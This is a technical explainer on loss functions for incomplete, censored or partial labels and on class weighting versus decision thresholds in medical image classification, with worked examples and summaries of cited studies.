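If p lists the true class probabilities and M is the known matrix linking classes to labels, Mp lists the label probabilities. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, restate Cid-Sueiro's result that a developer can turn an ordinary proper loss into one that is proper for the true class, using only the observed labels, if M has a left inverse. A left inverse is a matrix M⁺ with M⁺M equal to the identity, and one exists when different class probabilities always produce different label probabilities.

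Inverting the matrix in the example gives this corrected loss:

(1/0.7) L₁(q) − (0.3/0.7) L₀(q) for a marked case

L₀(q) for an unmarked case

Weighting the two lines by 0.7η and 1 − 0.7η gives ηL₁(q) + (1 − η)L₀(q), which is the expected loss with complete labels. With the Brier score, the correction is equivalent to using labels of 1.43 for marked cases and 0 for unmarked ones.

*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) describes this "backward" correction as one of two major classes of proper losses for incomplete or noisy labels. Its weakness is the negative weight. With the log loss, the loss on a marked case is −1.43 log q + 0.43 log(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. A network that memorises a single marked case can drive its training loss towards minus infinity, even though the expected loss has the right optimum. With the Brier score,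 the loss on a marked case never falls below −0.43.

*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) mentions a "forward" correction alongside the backward one. The forward correction applies the matrix to the forecast and leaves the labels unchanged. In the example, the log loss becomes −log(0.7q) for a marked case and −log(1 − 0.7q) for an unmarked one. The optimum is at 0.7q = 0.7η, so q = η, and the loss can't become negative.

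Both corrections depend on the matrix being right. If the developer assumes a marking rate of 80% when the true rate is 70%, a case with a true probability of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.44. If the developer assumes 60%, the same case gets 0.58, and every case with a true probability above 0.86 gets 1.

A matrix that is barely invertible amplifies estimation errors, even when the matrix itself is exactly right. Suppose annotators mislabel 45% of the examples in each of two classes. The share of positive labels then rises only from 0.45 to 0.55 as the true probability of the positive class rises from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in estimating that share becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability. If they mislabel 50%, the matrix has no inverse and the labels contain no information about the true class.

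### Labels that name several candidates

Annotators can also leave a choice open. Suppose half of the annotators distinguish tumour from oedema, and the other half mark both as "lesion":

| Observed label | Tumour | Oedema | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Oedema | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tumour or oedema | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has several left inverses. The simplest ignores the vague labels and counts the precise tumour and oedema labels twice. Others also use the vague labels. All the inverses lead to the same population optimum.

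If every annotator marks only "lesion", no left inverse exists. Pixels with probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) are both labelled "lesion" 10% of the time and "healthy" 90% of the time. No loss computed from these labels can distinguish the two pixels, however much data there is.

Cid-Sueiro shows that a developer does not always need to know the whole matrix. Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, give a condition that makes this precise for labels that are sets of candidates. For an input x, true class y and candidate set s, they require

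p(s | x, y) = C(x, s) if y is in s, and 0 otherwise

The set of candidate classes must contain the true class, and the probability that the annotator gives that set must be the same whichever of its members is true. For example, an annotator must be as likely to write "tumour or oedema" for a tumour pixel as for an oedema pixel that looks the same. This probability may differ between images, which several earlier methods did not allow. Wu and colleagues call such labels "proper", but the word here describes how the labels arise, not a property of a loss.

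The condition removes the need to know C. A set s appears with probability C(x, s) times the total true probability of its members, so the forward-corrected log loss is −log C(x, s) − log Σ qₖ, with the sum over the classes in s. The first term does not depend on the forecast. The developer can drop it and train on

−log Σ qₖ

This loss is proper, and strictly so whenever the underlying matrix has a left inverse.

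Wu and colleagues instead divide each vague label among its candidates in proportion to their true probabilities. For the pixel with probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.90), "tumour or oedema" counts as 0.2 of a tumour label and 0.8 of an oedema label. They prove that, for any loss, the expected loss then equals the ordinary one. But the weights depend on the probabilities the network is meant to learn, so Wu and colleagues use the network's current outputs in their place, starting from equal weights. For the log loss, this substitution is harmless if the weights are up to date, because the gradient is then the same as that of −log Σ qₖ. For other losses, the proof covers only the true weights.

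Labels that only rule out one class satisfy the condition if the annotator is equally likely to name each wrong class. With three classes, the backward-corrected loss for "not tumour" is then the oedema loss plus the healthy loss minus the tumour loss. For the same pixel, annotators write "not tumour" 49% of the time, "not oedema" 46% and "not healthy" 5%. The average weight on the tumour loss is therefore 0.46 + 0.05 − 0.49 = 0.02, which is the probability that the pixel is tumour.

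The condition fails when annotators label some classes vaguely more often than others. Suppose they write "tumour or oedema" for 80% of tumour pixels but only 20% of oedema pixels, perhaps because they hesitate to name a tumour. At a pixel where tumour and oedema each have a probability of 0.5, 10% of the labels are "tumour", 40% are "oedema" and 50% are vague. Training on −log Σ qₖ then gives tumour a probability of 0.2.

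It also fails in the 70% example. An unmarked case could belong to either class, but annotators leave all negatives unmarked and only 30% of positives. If the developer treats "unmarked" as the set "positive or negative", each unmarked case has a loss of −log 1 = 0. Only marked positives are then scored, so the model minimises its loss by outputting 1 everywhere.

### Merged background in segmentation

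Public collections of abdominal scans often outline a single organ. In a liver dataset, the label "background" really means "spleen, pancreas, kidney or true background". Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal loss and exclusion loss for partially supervised multi-organ segmentation*, therefore add up the network's probabilities for the merged classes before computing the loss. If qₘ is the total for merged class m and zₘ is 1 where the annotation gives that class, the two versions are

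marginal cross-entropy = −Σₘ zₘ log qₘ

marginal Dice loss = Σₘ [1 − 2 Σ zₘqₘ / (Σ zₘ + Σ qₘ)]

with the cross-entropy summed over pixels and the inner sums of the Dice version running over pixels too.

The cross-entropy version is both the log loss for candidate sets and the censored log loss, so it is strictly proper for the merged classes. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.1 for liver, 0.3 for kidney and 0.6 for true background. The network learns 0.1 for liver and 0.9 for everything else from scans with only the liver labelled, and 0.3 for kidney and 0.7 for everything else from scans with only the kidneys labelled. Together, these determine all three probabilities. If the developer had treated unlabelled kidneys as background, and one scan in four had kidney labels, the kidney output that minimised the expected loss would be 0.075 rather than 0.3.

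Combining datasets this way assumes that their scans are comparable. If the network can recognise from the image that a scan comes from the liver collection, its training doesn't determine how it should divide the remaining 0.9 on such scans. It has to apply what it learned about kidneys from scans that look different.

Marginalising does not change how the Dice loss combines pixels. For an organ that fills a small part of the scan, the organ's own Dice term dominates, so the best output is still 1 for pixels whose probability of belonging to the organ is above half the best attainable Dice score, and 0 for the rest.

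Shi and colleagues trained nnU-Net on 24 scans with labels for all five organs and 525 with labels for only one organ or both kidneys. The table gives the mean Dice score over the organs and test sets.

| Networks and training scans | Loss | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 24 fully labelled scans | Cross-entropy and Dice | 0.874 |
| Separate networks by organ, all scans labelling that organ | Cross-entropy and Dice | 0.900 |
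| One network, all scans | Marginal cross-entropy | 0.873 |
| One network, all scans | Marginal Dice | 0.876 |
| One network, all scans | Both marginal losses | 0.921 |
| One network, all scans | Both, plus exclusion losses | 0.931 |

The partly labelled scans helped, but mostly on test scans from the same collections. With both marginal losses, the Dice score rose by an average of 0.081 on those scans and by only 0.013 on the six test scans from the fully labelled collection. Much of the gain may therefore come from the network adapting to those collections' scanners and patients. The experiment didn't include a network trained to treat unlabelled organs as background, so it doesn't show how much harm that naive method would have done.

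The exclusion losses penalise the network for placing an unlabelled organ where the annotation shows a labelled one. Under a softmax, marginal cross-entropy already penalises this, so the extra term strengthens the penalty without adding information. It can also shift the optimum. If a pixel has a 0.5 probability of being liver and the network assigns the rest of its output to the kidney, adding the cross-entropy form of the exclusion loss with equal weight moves the best liver output from 0.5 to 0.59. The empirical support for exclusion is also modest. Of the seven weightings that combined marginal and exclusion losses, four scored below the 0.921 reached without exclusion.

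### Label-set losses

In *Label-set Loss Functions for Partial Supervision*, Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues (2021) ask whether adding up probabilities is the only reasonable approach. Under their starting axiom, if an annotation allows classes 1 and 2, the forecasts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) must all get the same loss, because the annotation gives no reason to prefer any of them.

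They then prove that there is only one way to convert an ordinary loss into one that satisfies the axiom, provided the ordinary loss is lowest exactly when prediction and target agree. The conversion replaces each predicted probability in the candidate set with the set's average and divides the label equally among the candidates. Applying it to cross-entropy gives the marginal version, up to a constant.

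The method needs both the equal division of vague labels and the averaging of predictions. Suppose lesion pixels are 20% tumour and 80% oedema, and half of them have only the vague label. If the developer skips the averaging, a model trained with cross-entropy learns a tumour share of 0.35, halfway between the true 0.2 and the 0.5 of an even split.

The axiom concerns only what happens inside a candidate set, so a loss can satisfy it without being proper. The marginal Dice loss is an example. So is the leaf-Dice loss, which Fidon and colleagues designed for images where annotators left out whole classes:

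leaf-Dice = 1 − (1/K) Σ꜀ [2 Σᵢ yᵢ꜀pᵢ꜀ / (Σᵢ yᵢ꜀ + Σᵢ pᵢ꜀ + ε)]

Here K is the number of classes, and yᵢ꜀ is 1 only if voxel i is annotated with class c alone. A second version squares the terms in the denominator. If nobody annotated class c in an image, the numerator for that class is zero and the class contributes no gradient. Predicting an annotated class at an unannotated voxel still raises the loss, because it increases the denominator. Deleting the unannotated voxels would let the network predict annotated classes there without penalty.

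The experiment used MRI volumes of fetal brains, with 18 fully annotated and 146 partly annotated volumes for training and 100 for testing. Each result comes from an ensemble of ten networks. The "soft-target" loss divides labels equally without averaging the predictions, so it violates the axiom. The table gives Dice scores in per cent.

| Tissue | Training volumes with this label | Only the 18 full volumes | Soft-target Dice | Marginal Dice | Leaf-Dice |
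|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 164 | 76.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Fluid outside the ventricles | 72 | 63.9 | 37.7 | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| Corpus callosum | 36 | 51.6 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 62.0 |
| Deep grey matter | 18 | 72.7 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 71.4 |
| Brainstem | 18 | 56.0 | 20.2 | 39.4 | 61.5 |

The extra data helped under all three losses for white matter, which is labelled in every volume. For the rarely labelled tissues, the marginal Dice network performed far worse with 146 added volumes than when trained on 18 volumes alone. Leaf-Dice avoided this, but both losses satisfy the axiom, so the axiom can't explain the difference. Developers who add partly labelled data should check each rarely labelled class separately, because an average over classes could hide such a collapse. Fidon and colleagues did not test marginal cross-entropy, so their results don't show whether a network trained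 with a loss that is proper for the merged classes would have collapsed too.

They also assume that annotators outlined all of each tissue they labelled. If an annotator misses part of the white matter, the candidate set for those voxels does not contain the true class, which is the same problem as in the 70% example.

Sometimes whole slices lack annotations. In *Partial annotations for the segmentation of large structures with low annotation cost*, Specktor Fadida, Link Sourani and colleagues (2022) computed the Dice loss only on annotated slices when outlining fetal bodies on MRI. They compared training on 30 scans with a fifth of the slices annotated against training on 6 fully annotated scans, which takes about the same annotation work. On scans from the same hospital, the best Dice scores were nearly equal, at 0.965 and 0.964. On scans from another hospital, mostly of younger fetuses,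 training on the partly annotated scans gave a higher score, 0.899 against 0.836. Annotators worked only on slices that contained the body, so the loss would have included too little background. The researchers therefore added the slices beyond both ends of the body as known background, which raised the Dice score from 0.936 to 0.942 in a separate experiment.

### Examples from one class only

A hospital may have a list of patients with a confirmed disease and a large sample of people whom nobody has tested. With only the first list, the best output is 1 for everyone. The second sample can stand in for the missing negatives if the developer knows the class prior π, the share of the population with the disease. The expected loss is then

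R = π E_P[L₁(q) − L₀(q)] + E_U[L₀(q)]

where E_P averages over the confirmed patients and E_U over the untested sample. Chiang and Sugiyama attribute this formula to du Plessis and colleagues (2015). It works because the untested sample is a mixture. Charging everyone in it as a negative overcharges for the share π who are really positive, and the term −πL₀ subtracts the excess.

The formula also requires the confirmed patients to be representative of everyone with the disease. Hospital lists often overrepresent severe cases, which recreates the problem of large and small tumours.

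An error in the assumed prior multiplies every predicted probability by the same factor, up to a limit of 1. If the true prior is 5% and the developer assumes 10%, a patient at 0.2 gets 0.4, and everyone above 0.5 gets 1. The prior serves the same purpose as the marking rate. If annotators mark 70% of positive cases, as in the earlier example, and 3.5% of all cases, the prior is 3.5/0.7 = 5%. Treating the whole dataset as the untested sample then gives exactly the backward correction. The negative term also makes the log loss unbounded again.

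A second method, from Ishida and colleagues (2018), needs no untested sample. Each positive example comes with a confidence r(x), the true probability that a case with those features is positive. As Chiang and Sugiyama give it, the expected loss is

R = π E_P[L₁(q) + ((1 − r)/r) L₀(q)]

For every positive case with confidence r, the population contains (1 − r)/r negative cases that look the same, and the second term accounts for them. Its weight is 1 at r = 0.5 and 99 at r = 0.01. The prior only rescales the total, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

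The confidences must be accurate and nowhere zero. For any strictly proper loss, the best output is the stated confidence, even if it is wrong, so the network can only extend the given probabilities to new cases. Small errors at low confidence also change the weights a lot. For example, stating 0.02 when the true value is 0.01 cuts the weight from 99 to 49. Cases that are never positive don't appear in the sample, so training does not constrain the output for them. If the confidences come from a saturated model that reports 1 for every positive, the second term vanishes and the best output is 1 everywhere.

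### Patients who leave a study early

Survival data have a similar gap, called right censoring. Researchers want to predict the time until an event, such as a relapse, but for some patients they know only that it had not happened when follow-up ended. Counting these patients as event-free causes the error from the opening example. Suppose each patient has a 0.2 probability of relapse in the first year and 0.3 in the second, and half of all patients leave after one year. The recorded two-year risk is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, but the true risk is 0.5.

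Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, build on the censored scores of de Punder and colleagues and censor the forecast in the same way as the data. With the log loss, an event observed at time y has a loss of −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. A patient who leaves the study at time y has a loss of −log(1 − F(y)), where F(y) is the forecast probability of an event by then. The second loss treats "later than y" as a candidate set.

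The Brier score for a two-year horizon needs weights. In the example, a patient who leaves after one year gets weight 0. A patient who relapses in the first year gets weight 0.5, because only half of such patients would have stayed for two years. All other patients get weight 1. The weighted share with a relapse is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.25, and the weighted share without one is also 0.25, so the best forecast is 0.5.

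Jonkers and colleagues prove that the method is proper if censoring is independent of the event time given the model's inputs and the researcher has the right distribution of follow-up times. Even then, the data determine the forecast only up to the end of follow-up. With two years of follow-up, a five-year risk is an extrapolation that researchers cannot check with any score based on the data.

The weights must also come from the follow-up times, not from the forecast under evaluation. Jonkers and colleagues compared the true distribution with four wrong ones in four simulated settings, and their scores ranked the true distribution first in all four. Among scores that recompute the weights from each forecast, the log version ranked it second in three settings, and the Brier versions ranked it last in a setting with forecasts built to exploit the weighting.

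They also trained networks on simulated patients with ten kinds of event, using the energy score, a proper score for several outcomes at once. On the censored data, the network whose loss accounted for censoring scored 1.338, close to the true distribution's 1.313, while a network that treated censored times as event times scored 1.640. On the full event times, which are known only because the data were simulated, the first network scored 14.3, the true distribution 9.5 and the second network 16.5. The first network therefore had large errors in the part of the distribution that censoring hides, despite its nearly perfect score on the censored data.

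Jonkers and colleagues predicted the time until two signs of acute kidney injury in intensive care patients, with discharge or death ending the observation. Accounting for censoring in the loss lowered the Brier score for an injury within 24 hours from 0.081 to 0.071. But doctors discharge patients who are recovering, and the sickest patients die, so the assumption of independent censoring holds only if the model's inputs capture nearly all of that difference in severity. Jonkers and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the results describe prediction under the hospital's actual pattern of discharges and deaths, not the risk patients would have faced had they stayed.

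## Putting unequal costs in the loss or in the decision threshold

Suppose that missing pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can give positive examples 99 times the weight of negative ones during training and flag every X-ray with an output above 0.5, or train on an unweighted proper loss, such as cross-entropy, and flag every X-ray with a probability above 0.01. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, both methods lead to the same decisions. In practice, the second has usually done as well or better, and its probabilities remain useful if the relative harm of the two errors changes. Weighting can still help if the model is very limited or is trained on few positive examples.

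### The optimum of weighted log loss

With weight w on positive examples, the expected log loss for a case with true probability η is

R(η, q) = −wη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q)

Its slope, −wη/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q), is zero at

q = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

Weighting therefore multiplies the odds by w. A true probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 5.2 to 1, which is an output of 0.84. A developer who knows the weight can undo this with

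η = q / (q + w(1 − q))

For a network with a sigmoid output, this amounts to subtracting log w from the logit, which is about 4.6 when w = 99. The table gives the best output for four true probabilities.

| True probability | Weight 1 | Weight 99 | Weight 9,999 | Only positives scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.998 | 1 |
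| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |

The correction works for any finite weight, but it relies on smaller and smaller differences between outputs as the weight grows. With a weight of 99, outputs of 0.985 and 0.995 correspond to true probabilities of 0.40 and 0.67, so software that stores two decimals loses much of what the network learned. If the loss is divided by w, the loss on positives becomes −log q and the loss on negatives shrinks towards zero as w grows. In the limit, only positives contribute to the loss, so every output is 1 and no formula can recover the true probabilities.

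*Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (2026) describes class weighting as training on a different population, in which positives are more common but look the same as before. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, giving them a weight of 99 produces the optimum for a population in which half of patients have it. The correction above is therefore the same as the one for a change in prevalence. It also applies if the developer copies each positive example 99 times or keeps only one negative in 99, because both methods have the same optimum as the weight. The paper says developers must evaluate the model on the original population, whichever method they used in training.

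### Why the decisions agree in the ideal case

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the expected cost is 99η for leaving a patient unflagged and 1 − η for flagging. Flagging has the lower expected cost when η exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The weighted output exceeds 0.5 under the same condition, 99η > 1 − η. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) gives the general rule that the best threshold on a true probability is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

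Applying both adjustments is a mistake. A model trained with a weight of 99 and used with a threshold of 0.01 would flag everyone whose chance of pneumonia is above about 1 in 10,000.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to several classes and to any table of benefits, which lists how much each answer is worth when each class is true. Their loss weights the penalties by these benefits. They prove that its best output for each answer is that answer's expected benefit, rescaled so that the outputs sum to 1. Choosing the answer with the highest output therefore gives the highest expected benefit. Suppose that correctly identifying tumour is worth 99 and any other correct answer 1. For the pixel with probabilities of 0.02 for tumour, 0.08 for oedema and 0.90 for healthy tissue, the best outputs are then 0.67, 0.03 and 0.30, so the model should answer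 "tumour".

By a second theorem, the true probabilities can be recovered from the outputs if the table of benefits, treated as a matrix, has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if, for example, two diseases need the same treatment and the user counts either diagnosis as correct for either disease. The outputs then contain no information about which of the two diseases is more likely.

### Tests on X-rays and photographs

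*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments that contradict what Autor and colleagues call the "aligned learning premise", that a model judged by cost-weighted errors should do better if its training loss has the same weights. This premise is the usual reason many developers expect weighting the loss to do more than set the right threshold.

They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding, and trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes (epochs) through the training data. In each experiment they gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other class. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the extra weight on the hardest class in each. They ran every experiment five times. For comparison, they trained the same networks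 without class weights and then applied the formula for the weighted optimum to the outputs.

The next table gives the average results on test images. The weighted networks were trained to minimise the weighted loss, so this measure should favour them. The utility is the average value of the model's decisions, with a correct answer for the emphasised class worth 99 times as much as any other correct answer.

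| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, corrected afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
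| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The networks trained without weights had the lower weighted loss in every row. Except for infiltration, their worst run beat the best run of the weighted networks. For pneumonia, their loss was lower at every epoch. Both kinds of network did best within the first ten epochs, so longer training would not have helped the weighted ones. A further experiment on the X-rays weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency, a common remedy for imbalance. The ordering was the same, with a loss of 0.723 with weights and 0.696 without.

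The evidence about decisions is weaker. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other diseases. Pneumonia appears in only about 0.3% of the images, so the test set has roughly 55 cases, and a few of them could account for the difference. All the figures also come from the epoch that scored best on the test images, so they overstate how well both methods perform. Autor and colleagues published the study as a working paper, without peer review.

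Weighted training beat unweighted training when the researchers left the unweighted outputs uncorrected. A developer who compares a weighted network with an ordinary one at the default threshold will therefore often conclude that weighting helps. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) makes a similar comparison in a theoretical model and finds that weighting lowers the error rate of the class with the higher error rate when the two classes are mildly separated, but raises it when they are far apart. The unweighted classifier keeps the cutoff it learned in training, so we can't tell from this result whether moving the cutoff would have worked as well.

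With only two classes, it may matter little whether the costs go in the loss or the threshold. Autor and colleagues report that in their earlier work, which treated pneumonia as a yes/no question, they found effects in the same direction that were statistically significant but small. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded that using the costs at all matters more than whether they are used in training or afterwards.

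### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results in economic terms. A loss gives a model an incentive to choose the right output, given what it has learned about a case, and an incentive to learn, meaning that the expected loss falls when the model becomes able to tell cases apart. Weighting gives the right incentive to choose, but they argue that it can weaken the incentive to learn.

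Suppose a model gives every patient in one group a probability of 0.5, and a new feature would let it put half of them at 0.3 and half at 0.7. In a second group every patient gets 0.02, and another feature would let the model put half at 0.001 and half at 0.039. The table shows how much each feature lowers the expected loss per patient. The weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and an average of 1.

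| What the model learns | Fall in unweighted log loss | Fall in weighted log loss |
|---|---|---|
| To divide 0.5 into 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| To divide 0.02 into 0.001 and 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Weighting reduces the gain from the first discovery by a factor of about 25. The best weighted outputs for 0.3 and 0.7 are 0.977 and 0.996, so telling these patients apart barely changes the loss. If only one class has weight, the best output is always 1 and no discovery lowers the loss. Autor and colleagues argue that larger weights in the same ratio would not help, because developers would have to lower the learning rate to compensate. They add that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so weighting might suit problems where the early learning is easy.

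But the first discovery doesn't affect the decision, because patients at 0.3 and at 0.7 are all far above the threshold of 0.01 and the doctor would treat them all. The weighted loss gives relatively more importance to the second discovery, which changes decisions. A weaker incentive to learn distinctions that the user doesn't need therefore can't by itself explain why the weighted networks did worse. It could if learning those distinctions also helped a network find features that are useful near the threshold, but the experiments don't test this.

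Another possible explanation is noise. The training set contains only about 190 X-rays with pneumonia, and a weight of 99 gives them almost a quarter of the total weight, so chance peculiarities of those few images influence the network much more. Autor and colleagues consider the related argument that unweighted estimates are more precise, but object that unweighted training should then have an advantage even without the correction. This objection is unconvincing because the uncorrected outputs estimate a different quantity, so their weighted loss would be high however well the network had learned. The measured losses support correcting the outputs afterwards, whichever explanation is right.

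Autor and colleagues also draw a lesson for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of that work concerns how to specify what people want, but their results suggest that even a correctly specified goal can be a poor training objective, and that developers may do better to let a system learn about the world first and then apply the goal to what it has learned. They expect this problem to grow as tasks become more complex. Their evidence comes from image classifiers with fixed classes and known costs, so it is only suggestive for systems that act over many steps.

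### Weights that stop working

Weighting can also have too little effect. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) trained networks with class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected the networks' decisions early in training, but after enough epochs, most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on CIFAR-10, where the share of pictures that a network classified as dogs followed the weights early in training but not later.

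We would expect this from a network large enough to fit every training example. Once the network assigns the correct label a probability near 1 on every training image, the weighted and unweighted losses are both close to zero, and the weights have almost no further effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores some of their effect. But the effective weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the harm of a missed diagnosis.

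If the effect of the weight has faded, a developer who relies on it and keeps the threshold at 0.5 may have a model that flags only patients who are more likely than not to be ill. A developer who instead corrects the outputs for a weight of 99 will turn a correct probability of 0.5 into 0.01. The developer can detect this second error by averaging the corrected outputs over new patients, because the average should be close to the share of patients who have the disease.

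### When the training loss matters

Moving the threshold can't supply information that the model never learned, so the choice of loss may matter a great deal when a model is too limited to learn everything. In the invented example, with 500 patients in each of the two groups, consider a model that can use only one of the two features. Training on unweighted log loss selects the first feature, because using it lowers that loss more. The model then gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.02, all above the threshold of 0.01, so it flags everyone and causes 740 false alarms. Training on the weighted loss selects the second feature. The model then leaves 250 patients at 0.001 unflagged, and the expected cost falls to 515, including the small chance of a miss. A model that could use both features would also reach 515, whichever loss it was trained on.

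Operations research has real cases of this kind. A company might predict travel times on each road and then compute the fastest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, point out that the usual squared error doesn't account for the route, so they train the prediction model on a loss based on the quality of the final decision. According to the review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), this led to better decisions than the usual approach in shortest-path, assignment and portfolio problems. These decisions combine many predictions, so a developer could not get the same benefit by moving one threshold.

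The choice of loss can also matter when positive examples are scarce. Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, trained 512 networks to tell cats from dogs when one class was 100 times as common as the other. They used a version of cross-entropy with three settings, one for the class weights and two that rescale and shift the logits. The AUC, which is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. Since the AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, changing the decision threshold could not have closed this gap.

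Careful tuning would not have closed the gap reliably either, because the three settings together explained only 11% of the variation in AUC. One of them, the shift in the logits, explained 95% of the variation in how many positives the networks found at a threshold of 0.5, so it mostly had the same effect as moving the threshold.

Lieberman and colleagues therefore trained each network on a family of losses. For each batch of training images, they drew a new value of the shift, used it in the loss and gave it to the network as an extra input, so the network had to learn to perform well at many trade-offs between misses and false alarms. With a 10:1 class imbalance, this made almost no difference. At 100:1 and 200:1, it improved or matched the average and the best results on all the datasets they tried, with the largest gains on images of melanoma, a skin cancer.

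They then trained 48 networks with each method on each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Training over a family gave a higher average AUC for every pair, by 0.010 on average. The best network for each pair improved by only 0.004 and the worst by 0.027, so the method mainly protects against bad settings. Some of the ordinary networks were trained on plain cross-entropy, so comparing against the best of them is a fair test of whether the loss can improve ranking. But the method doesn't use a single cost ratio in training, so its success doesn't support using the user's exact costs as weights.

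Komisarenko reaches a similar conclusion for costs that are uncertain during training. The thesis treats the false alarm's share of the total cost as a random quantity and uses the expected cost as the loss. This gives a mixture of threshold losses like those of Buja and colleagues, with the most weight on the thresholds the user is most likely to need. Unlike class weighting, this loss leaves the true probability as the best output and changes only how heavily it penalises errors at different probabilities.

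The thesis compared 63 such losses on six pairs of image classes under 99 assumptions about the costs. The loss built from a given assumption rarely performed best under that assumption, so matching the loss to the costs was usually not the best policy. The best all-round loss concentrated on thresholds between about 0.36 and 0.64, and was among the top ten for 53% of the assumptions, including many with unequal costs. In a comparison of four losses on nine datasets, that loss had an average rank of 1.2 for accuracy, against 3.3 for cross-entropy.

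Its probabilities were not always good. On a set of pneumonia X-rays, its log loss was 0.99, worse than the 0.86 of cross-entropy and the 0.69 of a model that always predicted 0.5. The thesis describes its datasets as balanced or only mildly imbalanced, so the results may not hold for diseases as rare as pneumonia was in Autor and colleagues' experiments.

### A rule for choosing

The default should be to train on an unweighted, strictly proper loss and put the costs in the threshold. If a hospital later decides that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, it can raise the threshold from 0.01 to 0.048 without retraining. It can also use the same model with different thresholds for different patients, for example if a missed pneumonia is more dangerous in someone frail.

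The developer must correct the probabilities for prevalence before applying the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines the prevalence correction and the threshold in one rule. For example, suppose a network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients outputs 0.9 for a patient. If only 1% of patients are sick where the network is used, the corrected probability is 0.083. The patient should then be flagged if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only four times as bad.

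This default depends on the probabilities being accurate near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, predicting 0.008 when the probability should be 0.02 changes the decision, but an error well above the threshold, such as predicting 0.6 instead of 0.7, does not. Checking the accuracy of such low predicted risks requires data from many patients.

Training a weighted model as well is worthwhile if the model is small, if there are only a few hundred positive examples, or if unweighted training gets stuck predicting the common class. The developer should correct the weighted model's outputs for the weighting, choose a threshold for each model on validation data, and compare the models' total costs on separate patients with the real mix of classes. If the surrounding software fixes the threshold at 0.5, the developer can add a constant to the unweighted model's logit instead of weighting the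 training.

If the weighted model has the lower cost, the developer should record the weight with the model, because recovering the probabilities without it requires fitting the outputs to new labelled cases. The weight should also be no larger than the comparison supports. If a miss seems so bad that no finite weight is high enough, the threshold is zero and the right decision is to treat everyone, which requires no model.

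## Repairing overconfidence in Dice-trained models

A developer may have good reasons to train on the soft Dice loss but still need probabilities, for example because surgeons want to know how uncertain a tumour's edge is. The most common repair is to add cross-entropy to the loss, but this probably helps least when the foreground is rare, which is when developers most want the Dice loss. Changing how training treats confident errors helps more and usually lowers the Dice score only slightly. Rescaling the outputs of a finished network takes the least effort, but it works only if the network still gives higher outputs to pixels that are more likely to be foreground.

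### Adding cross-entropy

Many developers already use this repair because nnU-Net sums the two losses by default. Under the summed loss, the best output for an uncertain pixel lies between the true probability and the 0 or 1 that would be best under soft Dice alone. The formula below is an original derivation, not a published result.

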